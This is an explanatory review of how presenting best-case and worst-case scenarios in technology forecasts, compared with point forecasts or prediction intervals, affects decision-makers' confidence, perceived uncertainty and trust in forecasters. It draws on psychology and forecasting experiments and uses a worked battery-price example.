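# Best-case and worst-case scenarios in technology forecasts and their effect on decision-makers' confidence

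## Forecast formats and the meanings of confidence

A technology forecast is an estimate of what a technology will cost, what it will be able to do, or how many people will use it by some future date. Governments rely on these estimates when they set subsidies or plan power grids, and companies when they decide whether to build a factory. An adviser presenting a forecast to a minister or a board can give one number, or she can describe a best case and a worst case and leave her listeners to think about everything in between. It is hard to tell which format makes decision-makers more confident, partly because a best and a worst case carry less information than they seem to, and partly because people who say they are "sure" may mean they are sure of the number, the spread of possible outcomes, or the adviser.

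### The same forecast in different formats

In an invented example, an adviser's best guess for the price of battery packs in 2035 is about $60 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage.

If she gives only that figure, she is making a **point forecast**, which is a single number or date. Her listeners don't learn how far off she could be. They also can't tell whether $60 is the most likely price, the average of the possible prices or the one with even odds on either side. These three differ whenever the price could land further above the forecast than below it.

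A **prediction interval** is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. Here the adviser gives $45–85 as an 80% interval, so she sees a one-in-five chance that the price will fall outside it, usually split evenly between above and below. Statisticians often calculate such ranges from the size of past errors. The textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* uses a forecast of 3,830 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 22. The 80% interval extends 1.28 × 22, or about 28, on each side of the forecast, from 3,802 to 3,858. The multiplier 1.28 comes from the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. These intervals usually widen as the forecast reaches further ahead.

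A **full probability distribution** covers every possible price. The adviser might put 10% on a price under $45, 35% on $45–60, 45% on $60–85 and 10% on anything higher. The two middle bands add up to her 80% interval, and a listener who cares about some other range can roughly estimate its probability too. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) used this format, asking people to assign a probability to each bin in a set that covered every outcome.

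A **scenario** is a short account of one way the future could go, usually without a probability. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement in the field than the word's reputation for vagueness suggests. In its synthesis, a scenario concerns the future and the external forces at work in it, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. A pack price of "$110" is therefore not a scenario on its own, but "export controls on graphite and slow mine openings hold pack prices at $110" is one, as is "cheap sodium cells and a glut of factories push prices down to $35".

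The two stories form a **scenario pair** when a forecaster presents them together as the bounds of the forecast. This is narrower than what Spaniol and Rowland describe, since their alternatives need not run from good to bad or set bounds. Some forecasters add a middle case, $60 in this example, which gives readers a point forecast with a bound on each side. Without a middle case, readers have to find a centre themselves. The obvious choice is the midpoint, $72.50, which is about a fifth higher than the adviser's best guess.

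### What the pair leaves unsaid

The adviser attached a probability to the range "$45 to $85" but none to "$35 to $110". Although the second looks like a wider version of the first, without a probability it doesn't establish how widely the adviser expects prices to vary. "Worst case" could mean the worst price anyone can imagine or the sort of price to expect one time in ten.

The standard deviation implied by a pair of bounds depends on their coverage, the share of outcomes they should contain. If outcomes are normally distributed, the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by twice the multiplier for that coverage, which is 1.28 for 80% and 2.33 for 98%. The range here is $75 wide, so the standard deviation is about $29 (75 ÷ 2.56) if the bounds cover 80% of outcomes and about $16 (75 ÷ 4.66) if they cover 98%.

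| If $35–110 covers | Standard deviation | Chance of a price above $110 | Chance of a price above $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of outcomes | $29 | 10% | 27% |
| 90% of outcomes | $23 | 5% | 22% |
| 98% of outcomes | $16 | 1% | 14% |

Suppose the minister is considering a storage scheme that loses money if packs cost more than $90. Two officials could read the same best-case and worst-case figures, one as an 80% range and the other as a 98% range, without either misreading the forecast. The first would put the chance of a loss at 27% and the second at 14%.

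The 80% interval of $45–85 also implies a standard deviation of about $16. A pair with 98% coverage therefore expresses nearly the same uncertainty as the interval, though it looks almost twice as wide. The bell curve is a simplification, because $60 does not lie midway between the bounds. A curve with a longer tail of high prices fits the adviser's numbers better. If the logarithm of the price follows a normal distribution, her 80% interval implies that the pair covers about 98% of outcomes. She can calculate this coverage because she has the interval, but listeners who have only the pair cannot.

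A prediction interval also leaves some of the uncertainty unspecified. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* gives the example of a farmer who has a range for next year's rainfall. To judge how likely different totals are, the farmer has to assume a shape for the distribution, perhaps without noticing. A reader given a best case and a worst case has to assume both the shape and the coverage, which is the probability that the outcome falls between the two.

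### Confidence in the number, the range and the adviser

To learn how a forecast affects listeners' confidence, researchers can measure at least three things. **Stated confidence** is how sure a person says they are of a forecast or decision, on a rating or probability scale. **Subjective uncertainty** is how widely the person thinks the outcome could vary, usually measured by the width of the range they give. **Source trust** is how competent and honest the person judges the forecaster to be.

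It is natural to assume that stated confidence and subjective uncertainty are one quantity seen from two sides, so that a surer person gives a narrower range. Peterson and Pitz (1988), in *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information*, found otherwise. They separated the belief that a given prediction is correct from beliefs about the values an unknown quantity could take, and ran four experiments in which they varied how much information people had. With more information people became more confident in their predictions. They also became more uncertain about the quantity, a result that the researchers called inconsistent with statistical theory. (In theory, relevant information should on average narrow the range.)

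They attribute this to people using the information in two ways. When people think about what could happen, each new fact suggests another possible outcome, and the range grows with the number of predictions they can come up with. When they ask whether their own prediction is right, they look to whatever they believe makes predictions accurate, which probably includes having plenty of information.

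For example, a board member in the battery case might read a one-page note, predict $60, rate her confidence at 5 out of 10 and give $50–70 as her 80% range. She then reads a thick dossier on mines, tariffs and cell chemistry. She still predicts $60, but her confidence rating rises to 7 and her 80% range doubles in width to $40–80.

Whether she has contradicted herself depends on what the 7 means. Under a normal curve, her first range implies a 48% chance that the price lands within $5 of $60, and her second implies only 25%. If she meant her rating as the chance of being that close, it should have gone down. But she may mean that her forecast now rests on better grounds, in which case there is no contradiction. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* uses the term "analytic confidence" for roughly this second meaning, an analyst's belief that she has a sound basis for her assessment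 of the uncertainty. It criticizes most scholars for using "confidence" to mean something else: a trait of the person, a property of the data, or a judgment made once the outcome is known. An experimenter who asks only "how confident are you?" can't tell which of these a respondent has in mind. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave people scenarios to read and also found that the range and the confidence rating can diverge.

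Trust in a source needs to be measured separately from confidence in its forecast, because a listener can think highly of an adviser and still doubt her number. Researchers can measure this trust through ratings or choices. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely*, showed people forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists and asked which team seemed more trustworthy, more knowledgeable and more competent, and which had the better models. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people make a forecast, showed them an adviser's, and recorded which of the two they chose. Choosing the adviser's forecast is an imperfect sign of trust, because a person may choose it out of doubt about her own.

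### When confidence is too high

None of these measures shows whether the confidence is deserved. Checking that requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. **Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If the battery adviser is well calibrated and gives 80% intervals for a hundred separate questions, about eighty of the outcomes should fall inside their intervals. A pack price of $90 in 2035 would be a miss, but one miss is little evidence about her calibration, since she should expect about twenty.

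Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Løhre and colleagues give the example of predicting that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35 and +35°C, which is almost certainly true but too wide to help someone decide what to pack. A wider range is more likely to be right, but it may suggest to the reader that the forecaster knows less. "Certain" can therefore refer either to how likely the forecast is to be right or to how much the forecaster seems to know, and the wording of a question can bring out either sense.

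The error that matters most here is **overprecision**, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow for the confidence claimed. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish it from two other kinds of overconfidence, thinking that you performed better than you did and thinking that you did better than other people. Soll and colleagues note that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Under a normal curve with the right centre, such an interval would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain the truth 90% of the time, so a $40 range for the battery price would grow to nearly $100.

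People can sincerely rate their confidence as low and still give a range that is much too narrow. Soll and colleagues tested whether people give narrow ranges because they don't realise how little they know. They used quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia, for which census data supply the true distribution. A good answer has to allow for both the real variation between commuters and the respondent's own ignorance of that variation. In three experiments, people's distributions were spread about as widely as the real ones, which left almost no allowance for ignorance. The respondents knew that they lacked knowledge but didn't know how to turn that into a wider spread.

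There is also some doubt about how literally the widths can be read. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern discusses a standard finding that people give ranges of very similar width whether asked for 50%, 90% or even 99% confidence, and treats it as a puzzle that simple overconfidence does not fully explain. Taken literally, a $40 range implies a standard deviation of about $30 at 50% confidence and about $8 at 99%. If people give the same $40 range for both, they are probably giving something like "a reasonable range" and paying little attention to the percentage. Li (2024) found that different measures of precision correlate less than they should if they captured a single trait. Width is still the best available measure of subjective uncertainty, but a difference in width between two groups who answered the same question is much safer evidence than the width itself.

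Wider ranges can be an improvement. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) asked people for a low value and a high value, with a 5% chance of the truth lying beyond each. The ranges were too narrow, as usual. When people had more information, they gave wider ranges and made more accurate predictions, so they were less overconfident.

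### The scenario method and its promise

Scenario planning developed as a remedy for confident single forecasts. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) says that government agencies in the United States and France began using it in the 1950s for policies whose effects would last decades, and that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell was the first business reported to use it, in the late 1960s. Shell had reason to look for something new. In 1965 it introduced a computer-driven system for planning cash flow, which it abandoned in the early 1970s after the system got a good deal wrong even within its six-year horizon (Harvard Business Review, 2013).

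Scenario planning owes its fame to the oil crisis of 1973. According to the company's own history of its scenarios (Shell, 2013), Shell's decision-makers were mentally prepared for the shock because they had already imagined it. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), who advocate the method, write in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* that one of the early scenarios did anticipate the tripling of oil prices, but the company ignored it because a small group of planners in London had not involved enough of the top leaders. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, finds considerable hyperbole in the management literature on the subject. The story of 1973 is thus poor evidence that scenarios change what managers believe, though it was good advertising for the method. Phadnis and colleagues report that by 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenario planning.

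Advocates promoted scenario planning to these companies largely as a cure for overconfidence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, an influential article for managers, opens by recommending that companies combat overconfidence and tunnel vision by constructing a variety of future scenarios. In the terms used here, this is mainly a promise about overprecision, that managers who have thought through several futures will stop giving ranges that are too narrow. They won't necessarily feel less sure of their decisions or trust the planners less. Widening the ranges also cures overprecision only if they widen by about as much as the record of misses requires.

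Checking a forecaster's calibration requires probabilities, and the pioneers of scenario planning disagreed about whether scenarios should have them. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, contrasts Ian Wilson's team at General Electric with Pierre Wack's at Shell. Wilson's team wrote four scenarios for the American consumer market of 1980 and gave them intuitive probabilities. Wack's team wrote two for international oil to the year 2000 and gave them no probabilities, because he considered scenarios pure conjecture. Most scenario pairs also lack probabilities. That is defensible for planners who want to broaden people's thinking, but it means that nobody can score the pairs for calibration, however many a forecaster publishes.

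## Why showing bounds could raise or lower confidence

When a forecaster gives a best case and a worst case without probabilities, readers have to judge for themselves how likely each one is. Several psychological theories bear on how people do this, but their predictions conflict about whether seeing both cases makes a reader more or less confident. Psychologists developed most of these theories to explain other judgments, such as how people estimate the chance of a flood or guess the number of countries in the United Nations, so applying them to a pair of scenarios takes some extrapolation.

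### Why a described outcome seems likelier

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments and found that people who explained or imagined a possibility became more confident that it was true. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an early example. People read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing why a patient might later have done something, such as committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought the patient was more likely to do it.

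Koehler argues that people who imagine an outcome temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. As they do, they notice the facts that fit and neglect the alternatives. A board member who reads about cheap sodium cells and a glut of factories imagines $35 battery packs. She remembers the new plants under construction and forgets about graphite. Any task that makes her treat the outcome as true should have this effect, so she doesn't have to write the explanation herself. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) go further and say that merely specifying an outcome makes it seem more likely, and that the effect is particularly strong when people imagine or explain it.

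Detail can strengthen the effect even though it doesn't make a scenario more probable. Two events can't both happen more often than either one does, so each added detail lowers a scenario's probability or at best leaves it unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasters follow this rule. They studied 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group's average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%.

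This is the **conjunction effect**. Tversky and Kahneman think it arises here because the invasion supplies a cause for the break in relations. People naturally ask how likely a break would be if Russia invaded, and the high answer raises their estimate of the chance that both events happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination or set bounds on judged probabilities, but they warn against relying mainly on scenarios to assess probabilities.

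These were all remote events, and nobody in the experiment saw both versions. The effect also shrinks when people think in numbers of cases. Asked about a health survey, 65% of students estimated a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. Only 25% made this error when asked how many men out of 100 fit each description. An adviser might weaken the effect in the same way by saying how many futures in a hundred end below $45, which a scenario pair alone does not show.

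### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability of A is its share of the total:

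P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Suppose the minister's storage scheme loses money if the pack price is above $90 in 2035, and call that outcome A. If A has a support of 3 in the minister's mind and "not A" has a support of 7, he judges the chance of a loss to be 3/(3 + 7), or 30%.

Now an official splits A into two routes, export controls on graphite and slow mine openings. The minister gives one route a support of 2 and the other 2.5. The total of 4.5 exceeds the original 3 because the descriptions remind him of possibilities he had overlooked or make them more prominent. His estimate rises to 4.5/11.5, or 39%, although he has learned nothing new about battery prices.

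In the theory, as *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) describes it, the support for a split description lies between the support for the original description and the total support for its parts. The minister's estimate could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 39%. Splitting seems to affect professionals too. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced auditors judged a possibility more than twice as likely after it had been split into four.

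Splitting the alternative has the opposite effect. If the official describes two ways for prices to stay below $90, with supports of 4 and 5, the estimated chance of a loss falls from 30% to 3/12, or 25%. If she describes the ways to reach both outcomes, the estimate is 4.5/13.5, or 33%. A scenario pair could therefore leave the minister's estimate close to where it started, because the stories offset each other.

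His sense of the spread could change more. Suppose he at first agrees with the adviser that the price has an 80% chance of falling between $45 and $85, and he assigns support of 8 to that range and 2 to everything outside it. If vivid stories about $35 and $110 double the outside support to 4, his estimate for the range drops to 8/12, or 67%. He would then need a wider range to feel 80% sure. Advocates of scenario planning want roughly this effect, but it depends on describing both extremes and not the middle.

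A point forecast should have the opposite effect. Brenner and Koehler, in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that people who judge one possibility among several group the rest into a single alternative. That alternative loses support, so the possibility they are judging looks too likely. A reader given only the figure $60 must compare it with "some other price", which is hard to picture.

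Support theory also suggests how extra information could raise confidence faster than accuracy. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people, mostly Stanford students, about fictional undergraduates who were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants judged the probability of each major from one course the undergraduate had taken. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to more for all except seven participants. The totals were higher when the course fitted all four majors fairly well, as statistics did, than when it fitted them poorly, as French literature did. A relevant course therefore raised people's confidence in every major, even though only one could be right.

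A long report on batteries could work the same way if it contained good evidence for both low and high pack prices. The reader might become more confident in each scenario and less able to rule either out. That would match the pattern Peterson and Pitz found.

### What a second story does to the first

Schoemaker argues that a manager who pictures only one future keeps finding reasons to believe in it, and that scenarios counter this tendency by presenting other plausible futures. If he is right, showing a manager a best case and a worst case should lower confidence in whichever outcome the manager favoured.

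Hirt and Markman tested a version of this idea on 307 psychology students. The students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw their answers to questions about taking risks. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the data showed no link between riskiness and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why riskiness might not matter. A control group explained nothing. Everyone rated the real relationship between riskiness and success on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

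The control group averaged 8.2. Students who had explained a positive relationship averaged 10.1, and those who had explained a negative one averaged 5.9. Other groups explained one relationship and then a different one, and their averages ranged from 8.2 to 8.9. These were not significantly different from the control group's average, so the second explanation had removed the bias left by the first.

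The students' confidence in their own estimates was about the same in every group, between 7.4 and 8.3 on a 13-point scale. Hirt and Markman distinguish this from confidence in the outcome a person first considered, which they expected a second explanation to reduce. A board member could likewise become less confident in $35 packs after reading the worst case, but be as sure of her new estimate as she was of her old one.

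As a second explanation, "no relationship" worked as well as the reverse relationship, which suggests that a middle case might weaken the influence of a best case as well as a worst case would. Students' written reasons suggest that they had started to consider other possibilities, including ones nobody had asked them to explain. They did not simply settle on a midpoint between the two relationships they had explained. In a later experiment, the effect depended on whether the alternative seemed plausible. Forecasters who choose very extreme bounds may lose the benefit, since readers can dismiss a far-fetched worst case and keep believing the best one.

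The experiment supports giving readers two scenarios instead of one, but it is much weaker evidence that two scenarios are better than a plain number. In their reasons, students who had explained one possible relationship mentioned 1.29 on average, those who had explained two mentioned 1.58, and the control group, who had explained none, mentioned 1.55. A second explanation thus brought students back to roughly where they would have been with none.

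Two scenarios might also change what kind of uncertainty readers think they face. The manuscript *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty* distinguishes questions that someone could know the answer to, such as which of two American states is larger, from questions that seem to depend on chance, such as who will win a basketball game. People gave more extreme probabilities when the answer seemed knowable, even with equally strong evidence. The manuscript models the odds as the ratio of the evidence on the two sides, raised to a power k. In a study of 36 basketball fans, k was 3.36 for geography and 1.71 for basketball, so evidence favouring one side by 1.5 to 1 becomes a probability of 80% in geography and 67% in basketball.

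On the manuscript's rating scale, one sign that uncertainty comes from chance is that an outcome "could play out in different ways on similar occasions." A best case and a worst case show two such ways. Readers who had thought a good analyst could work out the 2035 battery price might start to see it as partly a matter of luck and move their probabilities towards 50%. This is a conjecture, since no experiment in the manuscript used scenario pairs.

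### Unequal weight for the worst case

So far the best and worst cases have had equal weight, but people often weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. If the minister gives the worst case twice the weight of the best, his estimate moves from the midpoint of $72.50 to $85, only $5 below the price at which his scheme loses money.

This prediction may be wrong because a bad outcome can matter more to someone without seeming more likely. The minister may still expect $60 but refuse the scheme because he couldn't defend the loss. He would then have less confidence in the decision but the same confidence in the forecast.

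Tversky and Kahneman also give a reason why the best case might be more convincing than the worst case. Thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose cheap packs need three independent developments, each with an 80% chance. Each step seems likely, but the chance of all three is only 51%. The remaining 49% is spread over many ways of failing, none of which makes as convincing a story.

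### What readers infer about the forecaster

Readers also judge the person who made the forecast. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe choosing a range's width as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They told people that the UN had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, 140–150 or 50–300. Ninety percent preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the correct number.

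Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, give the measure of accuracy behind this result. The error is divided by the width of the range:

normalized error = (t − m) / g

Here t is the true answer, m is the best guess or the midpoint of the range, and g is the width of the range. The result is (159 − 145)/10, or 1.4, for 140–150, and (159 − 175)/250, or about −0.06, for 50–300. Ignoring the sign, the wide range is over twenty times as accurate by this measure, so the people who preferred the narrow one must have cared a good deal about width.

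In the full model, wider ranges are less informative. Suppose, for example, that a reader penalizes an estimate by its absolute normalized error plus a weight times the natural logarithm of its width. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 3.7 for the narrow range and 5.6 for the wide one, so the reader prefers the narrow range. With a weight of 0.2, the penalties are 1.9 and 1.2, so the reader prefers the wide range.

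Yaniv and Foster also point out that listeners can reward an estimate for being informative as soon as they hear it, but have to wait to reward its accuracy. This favors informative answers in technology forecasting, where a battery adviser would have to wait until 2035 to get credit for accuracy. By then a range might protect her reputation, because a miss looks worse when the forecaster claimed more precision. For example, the ranges 120–140 and 130–132 both miss the true number of UN members, but their normalized errors (the distance from the midpoint to the true number, divided by the width of the range) are about 1.5 and 14.

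Readers have some reason to take a wide range as a sign of ignorance. In three studies with 42 general-knowledge questions, Yaniv and Foster found that people gave wider ranges where their errors were larger, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. But this inference could mislead someone reading a scenario pair. The battery adviser could lose credibility by giving $35–110 instead of $45–85, although the two ranges express nearly the same uncertainty.

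Whether readers want precision may depend on the subject. Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, argue that investors first ask whether a single number or a range suits the subject. Under this **congruence principle**, investors want a forecast to be as precise as the subject allows. For example, it would seem evasive to give a range for the number of school days next year, and absurd to forecast a 2035 battery price to the nearest cent. Du and colleagues call the process "non-compensatory" because a forecast's other merits can't make up for the wrong kind of precision. Du and Budescu (2005), in *The Effects of Imprecise Probabilities and Outcomes in Evaluating Investment Options*, had already challenged the common assumption that people simply dislike vagueness.

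The congruence principle doesn't cover what readers conclude about an adviser who chooses to show bounds, but **attribution theory** can help explain it. In this theory, people explain what others do by either the person or the circumstances. If every battery analyst gives a wide range, readers will probably attribute the uncertainty to the subject and think no less of any of them. But if one adviser gives $35–110 and her rivals all say $60, readers will attribute the difference to her. Their trust in her may rise if they decide she understands the limits of what anyone can know, or fall if they decide she knows less than her rivals or is protecting herself from blame.

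These inferences can also move the two parts of source trust, honesty and competence, in opposite directions. A reader might think the adviser more honest for admitting what could go wrong but less competent for failing to narrow the range of outcomes. An experiment that measured trust only with the question "How much do you trust this forecaster?" could find no effect because the two changes cancelled out.

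### Predictions for the three measures

The table shows what each theory implies for a reader who sees a best-case and a worst-case scenario instead of a point forecast. The entries for stated confidence specify what the reader is confident about, because the same pair of scenarios could raise her confidence in one thing and lower it in another.

| Theory | Stated confidence | Subjective uncertainty | Source trust |
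|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination and explanation | Higher in the case she dwells on | Lower if one case dominates, higher if both are vivid | No clear prediction |
| Conjunction effect | Higher in the more detailed case | Higher if both cases are detailed | No clear prediction |
| Support theory | Higher in each extreme, lower in the central forecast | Higher | No clear prediction |
| More information | Higher in her own prediction | Higher if the information supports both cases | No clear prediction |
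| Alternatives break the hold of one story | Lower in the outcome she favoured, unchanged in her own estimate | Higher | No clear prediction |
| Outcome seems a matter of chance | Lower, with probabilities nearer 50% | Higher | No clear prediction |
| Worst case weighs more | Lower in a decision exposed to the worst case | Range shifts towards the worst case | No clear prediction |
| Accuracy–informativeness trade-off | Lower in a forecast too wide to use | Higher, because width signals error | Lower at first, but better protected after a miss |
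| Congruence principle | Higher if the subject seems to call for a range, lower if it doesn't | No clear prediction | Higher or lower on the same condition |
| Attribution theory | Follows source trust | No clear prediction | Higher if bounds suggest knowledge of the limits, lower if they suggest ignorance or evasion |

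## Experiments on people who forecast from scenarios

Few researchers have had people read best-case and worst-case scenarios and then make their own forecasts, to test whether the scenarios make them more or less confident. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature for their 2014 paper and found three experiments on scenario planning and managerial judgment, all with students. Two of them dealt with confidence and reached opposite conclusions. Forecasting researchers have also run experiments on product demand, where they can compare people's forecasts with a known right answer.

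People in the field are still concerned about the shortage. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues argue that the coronavirus pandemic made an already pressing need for evidence more urgent. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) mention three controlled experiments of their own in their response to commentators, *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science: A reply*.

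### Surer but no more accurate

In an early test, Schnaars and Topol (1987) asked people to make point forecasts from a time series, a record of past values at regular intervals. Optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate, according to the review of earlier work in Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts* (2019).

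Schnaars and Topol also considered whether readers might settle on one favourite scenario and discount the rest. A middle case is an obvious favourite because it looks like the actual forecast, while the extremes look like caveats. If readers treat it that way, adding a middle case could defeat the purpose of showing the extremes.

Kuhn and Sniezek tested more directly whether a conflicting scenario makes people less sure. They had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two or none about how a quantity might change, then forecast that quantity over the next fifty years. The quantities included Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Reading any scenario raised confidence in the forecasts, and people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one. The number and type of scenarios did affect participants' subjective uncertainty.

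Peterson and Pitz's idea that people feel surer when they have more information fits the result better than the view of scenario planning advocates, who would have expected the conflicting stories to lower confidence. Two stories about Chicago are more information than one, even if they contradict each other.

*Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* suggests another reason. In its experiments, explaining something in several ways had benefits, including making people more willing to delay action and look for more information. But there was also evidence that people with several good explanations felt they didn't need more data. A minister who has read a best case and a worst case might likewise feel that he has considered enough possibilities.

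### Why Schoemaker found the opposite

Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students choose strategic issues and forecast related figures, such as profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues interpret this as a fall in confidence, which conflicts with the rise that Kuhn and Sniezek found, and suggest two possible reasons for the difference.

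Of these experiments, only Kuhn and Sniezek's had a control group. Schoemaker compared students' ranges before and after they used scenarios, so anything else that changed in between could have affected the result. Students might widen a range the second time because they have had longer to think or have guessed what the exercise is for.

The other is that the MBA students knew more about their subjects. Someone who forecasts the market share of a company she knows has already imagined its future, and a scenario can remind her of threats she left out. A psychology student has probably never thought about what Chicago's murder rate will be in fifty years, so the scenario may be most of the information he has, and he feels more confident with it than without it.

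A third difference, in what the studies measured, may matter more than the other two. Schoemaker measured the width of ranges, which reflects subjective uncertainty, while Kuhn and Sniezek found a rise in stated confidence. The two results don't conflict if the same exercise can increase both. Testing this requires an experiment with both measures and a control group, and the best example of one did not use scenarios.

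### Spelling out every outcome

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, asked people for a probability distribution over every possible outcome, which is more thorough than asking for two extremes. Haran and others had found in 2010 that this seemed to reduce overprecision. In their study, the 90% ranges implied by people's distributions were wider than those other people gave directly, and they contained the truth more often.

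Hu and Simmons saw a problem with that comparison. Someone who thinks a football team can't score 43 points might still put 2% in that box because the box is there, which would make her implied range wider than the range she actually believes. To avoid this, Hu and Simmons asked everyone for a best guess and used the same questions to measure their confidence in it.

In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score in an upcoming game. Some then assigned probabilities to eight score bands, others gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the score, and a control group did neither. All the fans rated their confidence that their prediction was within 5 points of the actual score and estimated the probability of this.

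Fans who had filled in a distribution gave probabilities about 4 percentage points higher than the control group, and confidence ratings about 0.6 higher on a nine-point scale. Their extra confidence was not justified. Across the experiment, people gave their predictions an average 60.5% chance of being within 5 points, but only 37.7% were that close.

Another experiment asked 1,816 people what share of the survey's respondents had a given preference, such as Thanksgiving over Christmas. Filling in a distribution again raised the probability people gave of being close, by 4 to 5 points. This happened whether they made their best guess before or after the distribution, and their guesses were no more accurate. Other people gave a 90% range, which is the closest these experiments come to a scenario pair because it requires naming a low and a high outcome. Their confidence was not detectably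 different from the control group's.

In a similar experiment with 1,213 people, full distributions did not significantly change confidence, but across the ten experiments confidence usually rose. Hu and Simmons had expected it to fall. In three of the experiments they tried measures to lower it, but all of them failed or backfired. They concluded from the last two experiments that assigning probabilities to outcomes reinforces what people already believe.

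In most of the experiments where Hu and Simmons could compare ranges, people who filled in distributions had wider ranges, as in the earlier research. The same task therefore produced both wider ranges and higher confidence. A researcher could have concluded that it reduced overconfidence or increased it, depending on whether they recorded only the ranges or only the confidence ratings. This may help explain why Schoemaker's result disagrees with Kuhn and Sniezek's.

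Hu and Simmons trusted the ratings more, partly because they better predicted whether people would bet on their own forecasts. The correlation with betting was 0.28 for the confidence measures, −0.05 for the width of ranges given directly and −0.11 for the width of ranges implied by distributions. A correlation of 0.28 is modest, but the widths had almost no relation to betting. These results don't prove that Schoemaker's wider ranges were an artefact, since his students gave their ranges directly, but they do mean that wider ranges alone are weak evidence that scenarios made anyone less sure.

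### Forecasting demand for phones and tablets

Goodwin and colleagues studied how scenario pairs affect forecasts and the decisions that follow. They recruited 68 business students from a forecasting course at Bilkent University. Each student saw charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over the previous 20 weeks.

The researchers generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast for week 21 was 125 for every product. The noise had a standard deviation of 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the other three.

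A control group of 23 students saw only the charts. Another 23 also read a mildly worded pair of scenarios for each product, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and the remaining 22 also read a strongly worded pair. For "Product K", the optimistic scenario described a well-designed phone with good reviews, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. In the mild version, demand might be slightly higher or somewhat lower. The strong version included "significantly lower demand" if customers heard about the dispute. The researchers left out a middle case because they wanted students to think about the extremes.

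For each product, the students gave a point forecast, the probability that demand would fall within 5% of it, and the number of units they would make. The table compares their answers with the output of Forecast Pro, a commercial package given the same 20 weeks of data. The mean error is the average distance between the forecast and 125, and the last two columns are spreads calculated from the stated probabilities.

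| | Mean error (units) | Implied standard deviation when the true one was 12.5 | Implied standard deviation when the true one was 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Mild pair | 24.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Strong pair | 23.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Forecast Pro | 10.7 | 13.1 | 27.7 |

Students who read scenarios made errors about 40% larger than those who saw only the charts. The difference between the mild and strong pairs was not significant, either because the wording was too similar or because people have trouble turning the strength of a verbal argument into a number.

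The experiment puts scenarios at a disadvantage because nothing in the stories was relevant to the made-up demand for week 21. A real planner who hears that a supplier might stop delivering has good reason to lower her forecast. The experiment therefore can't show whether useful information in a scenario would make up for the harm. But each student had read one reason to forecast higher and one to forecast lower. If they had weighed the two about equally, their forecasts should have stayed close to those they would have made from the charts alone.

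### From a stated probability to a spread

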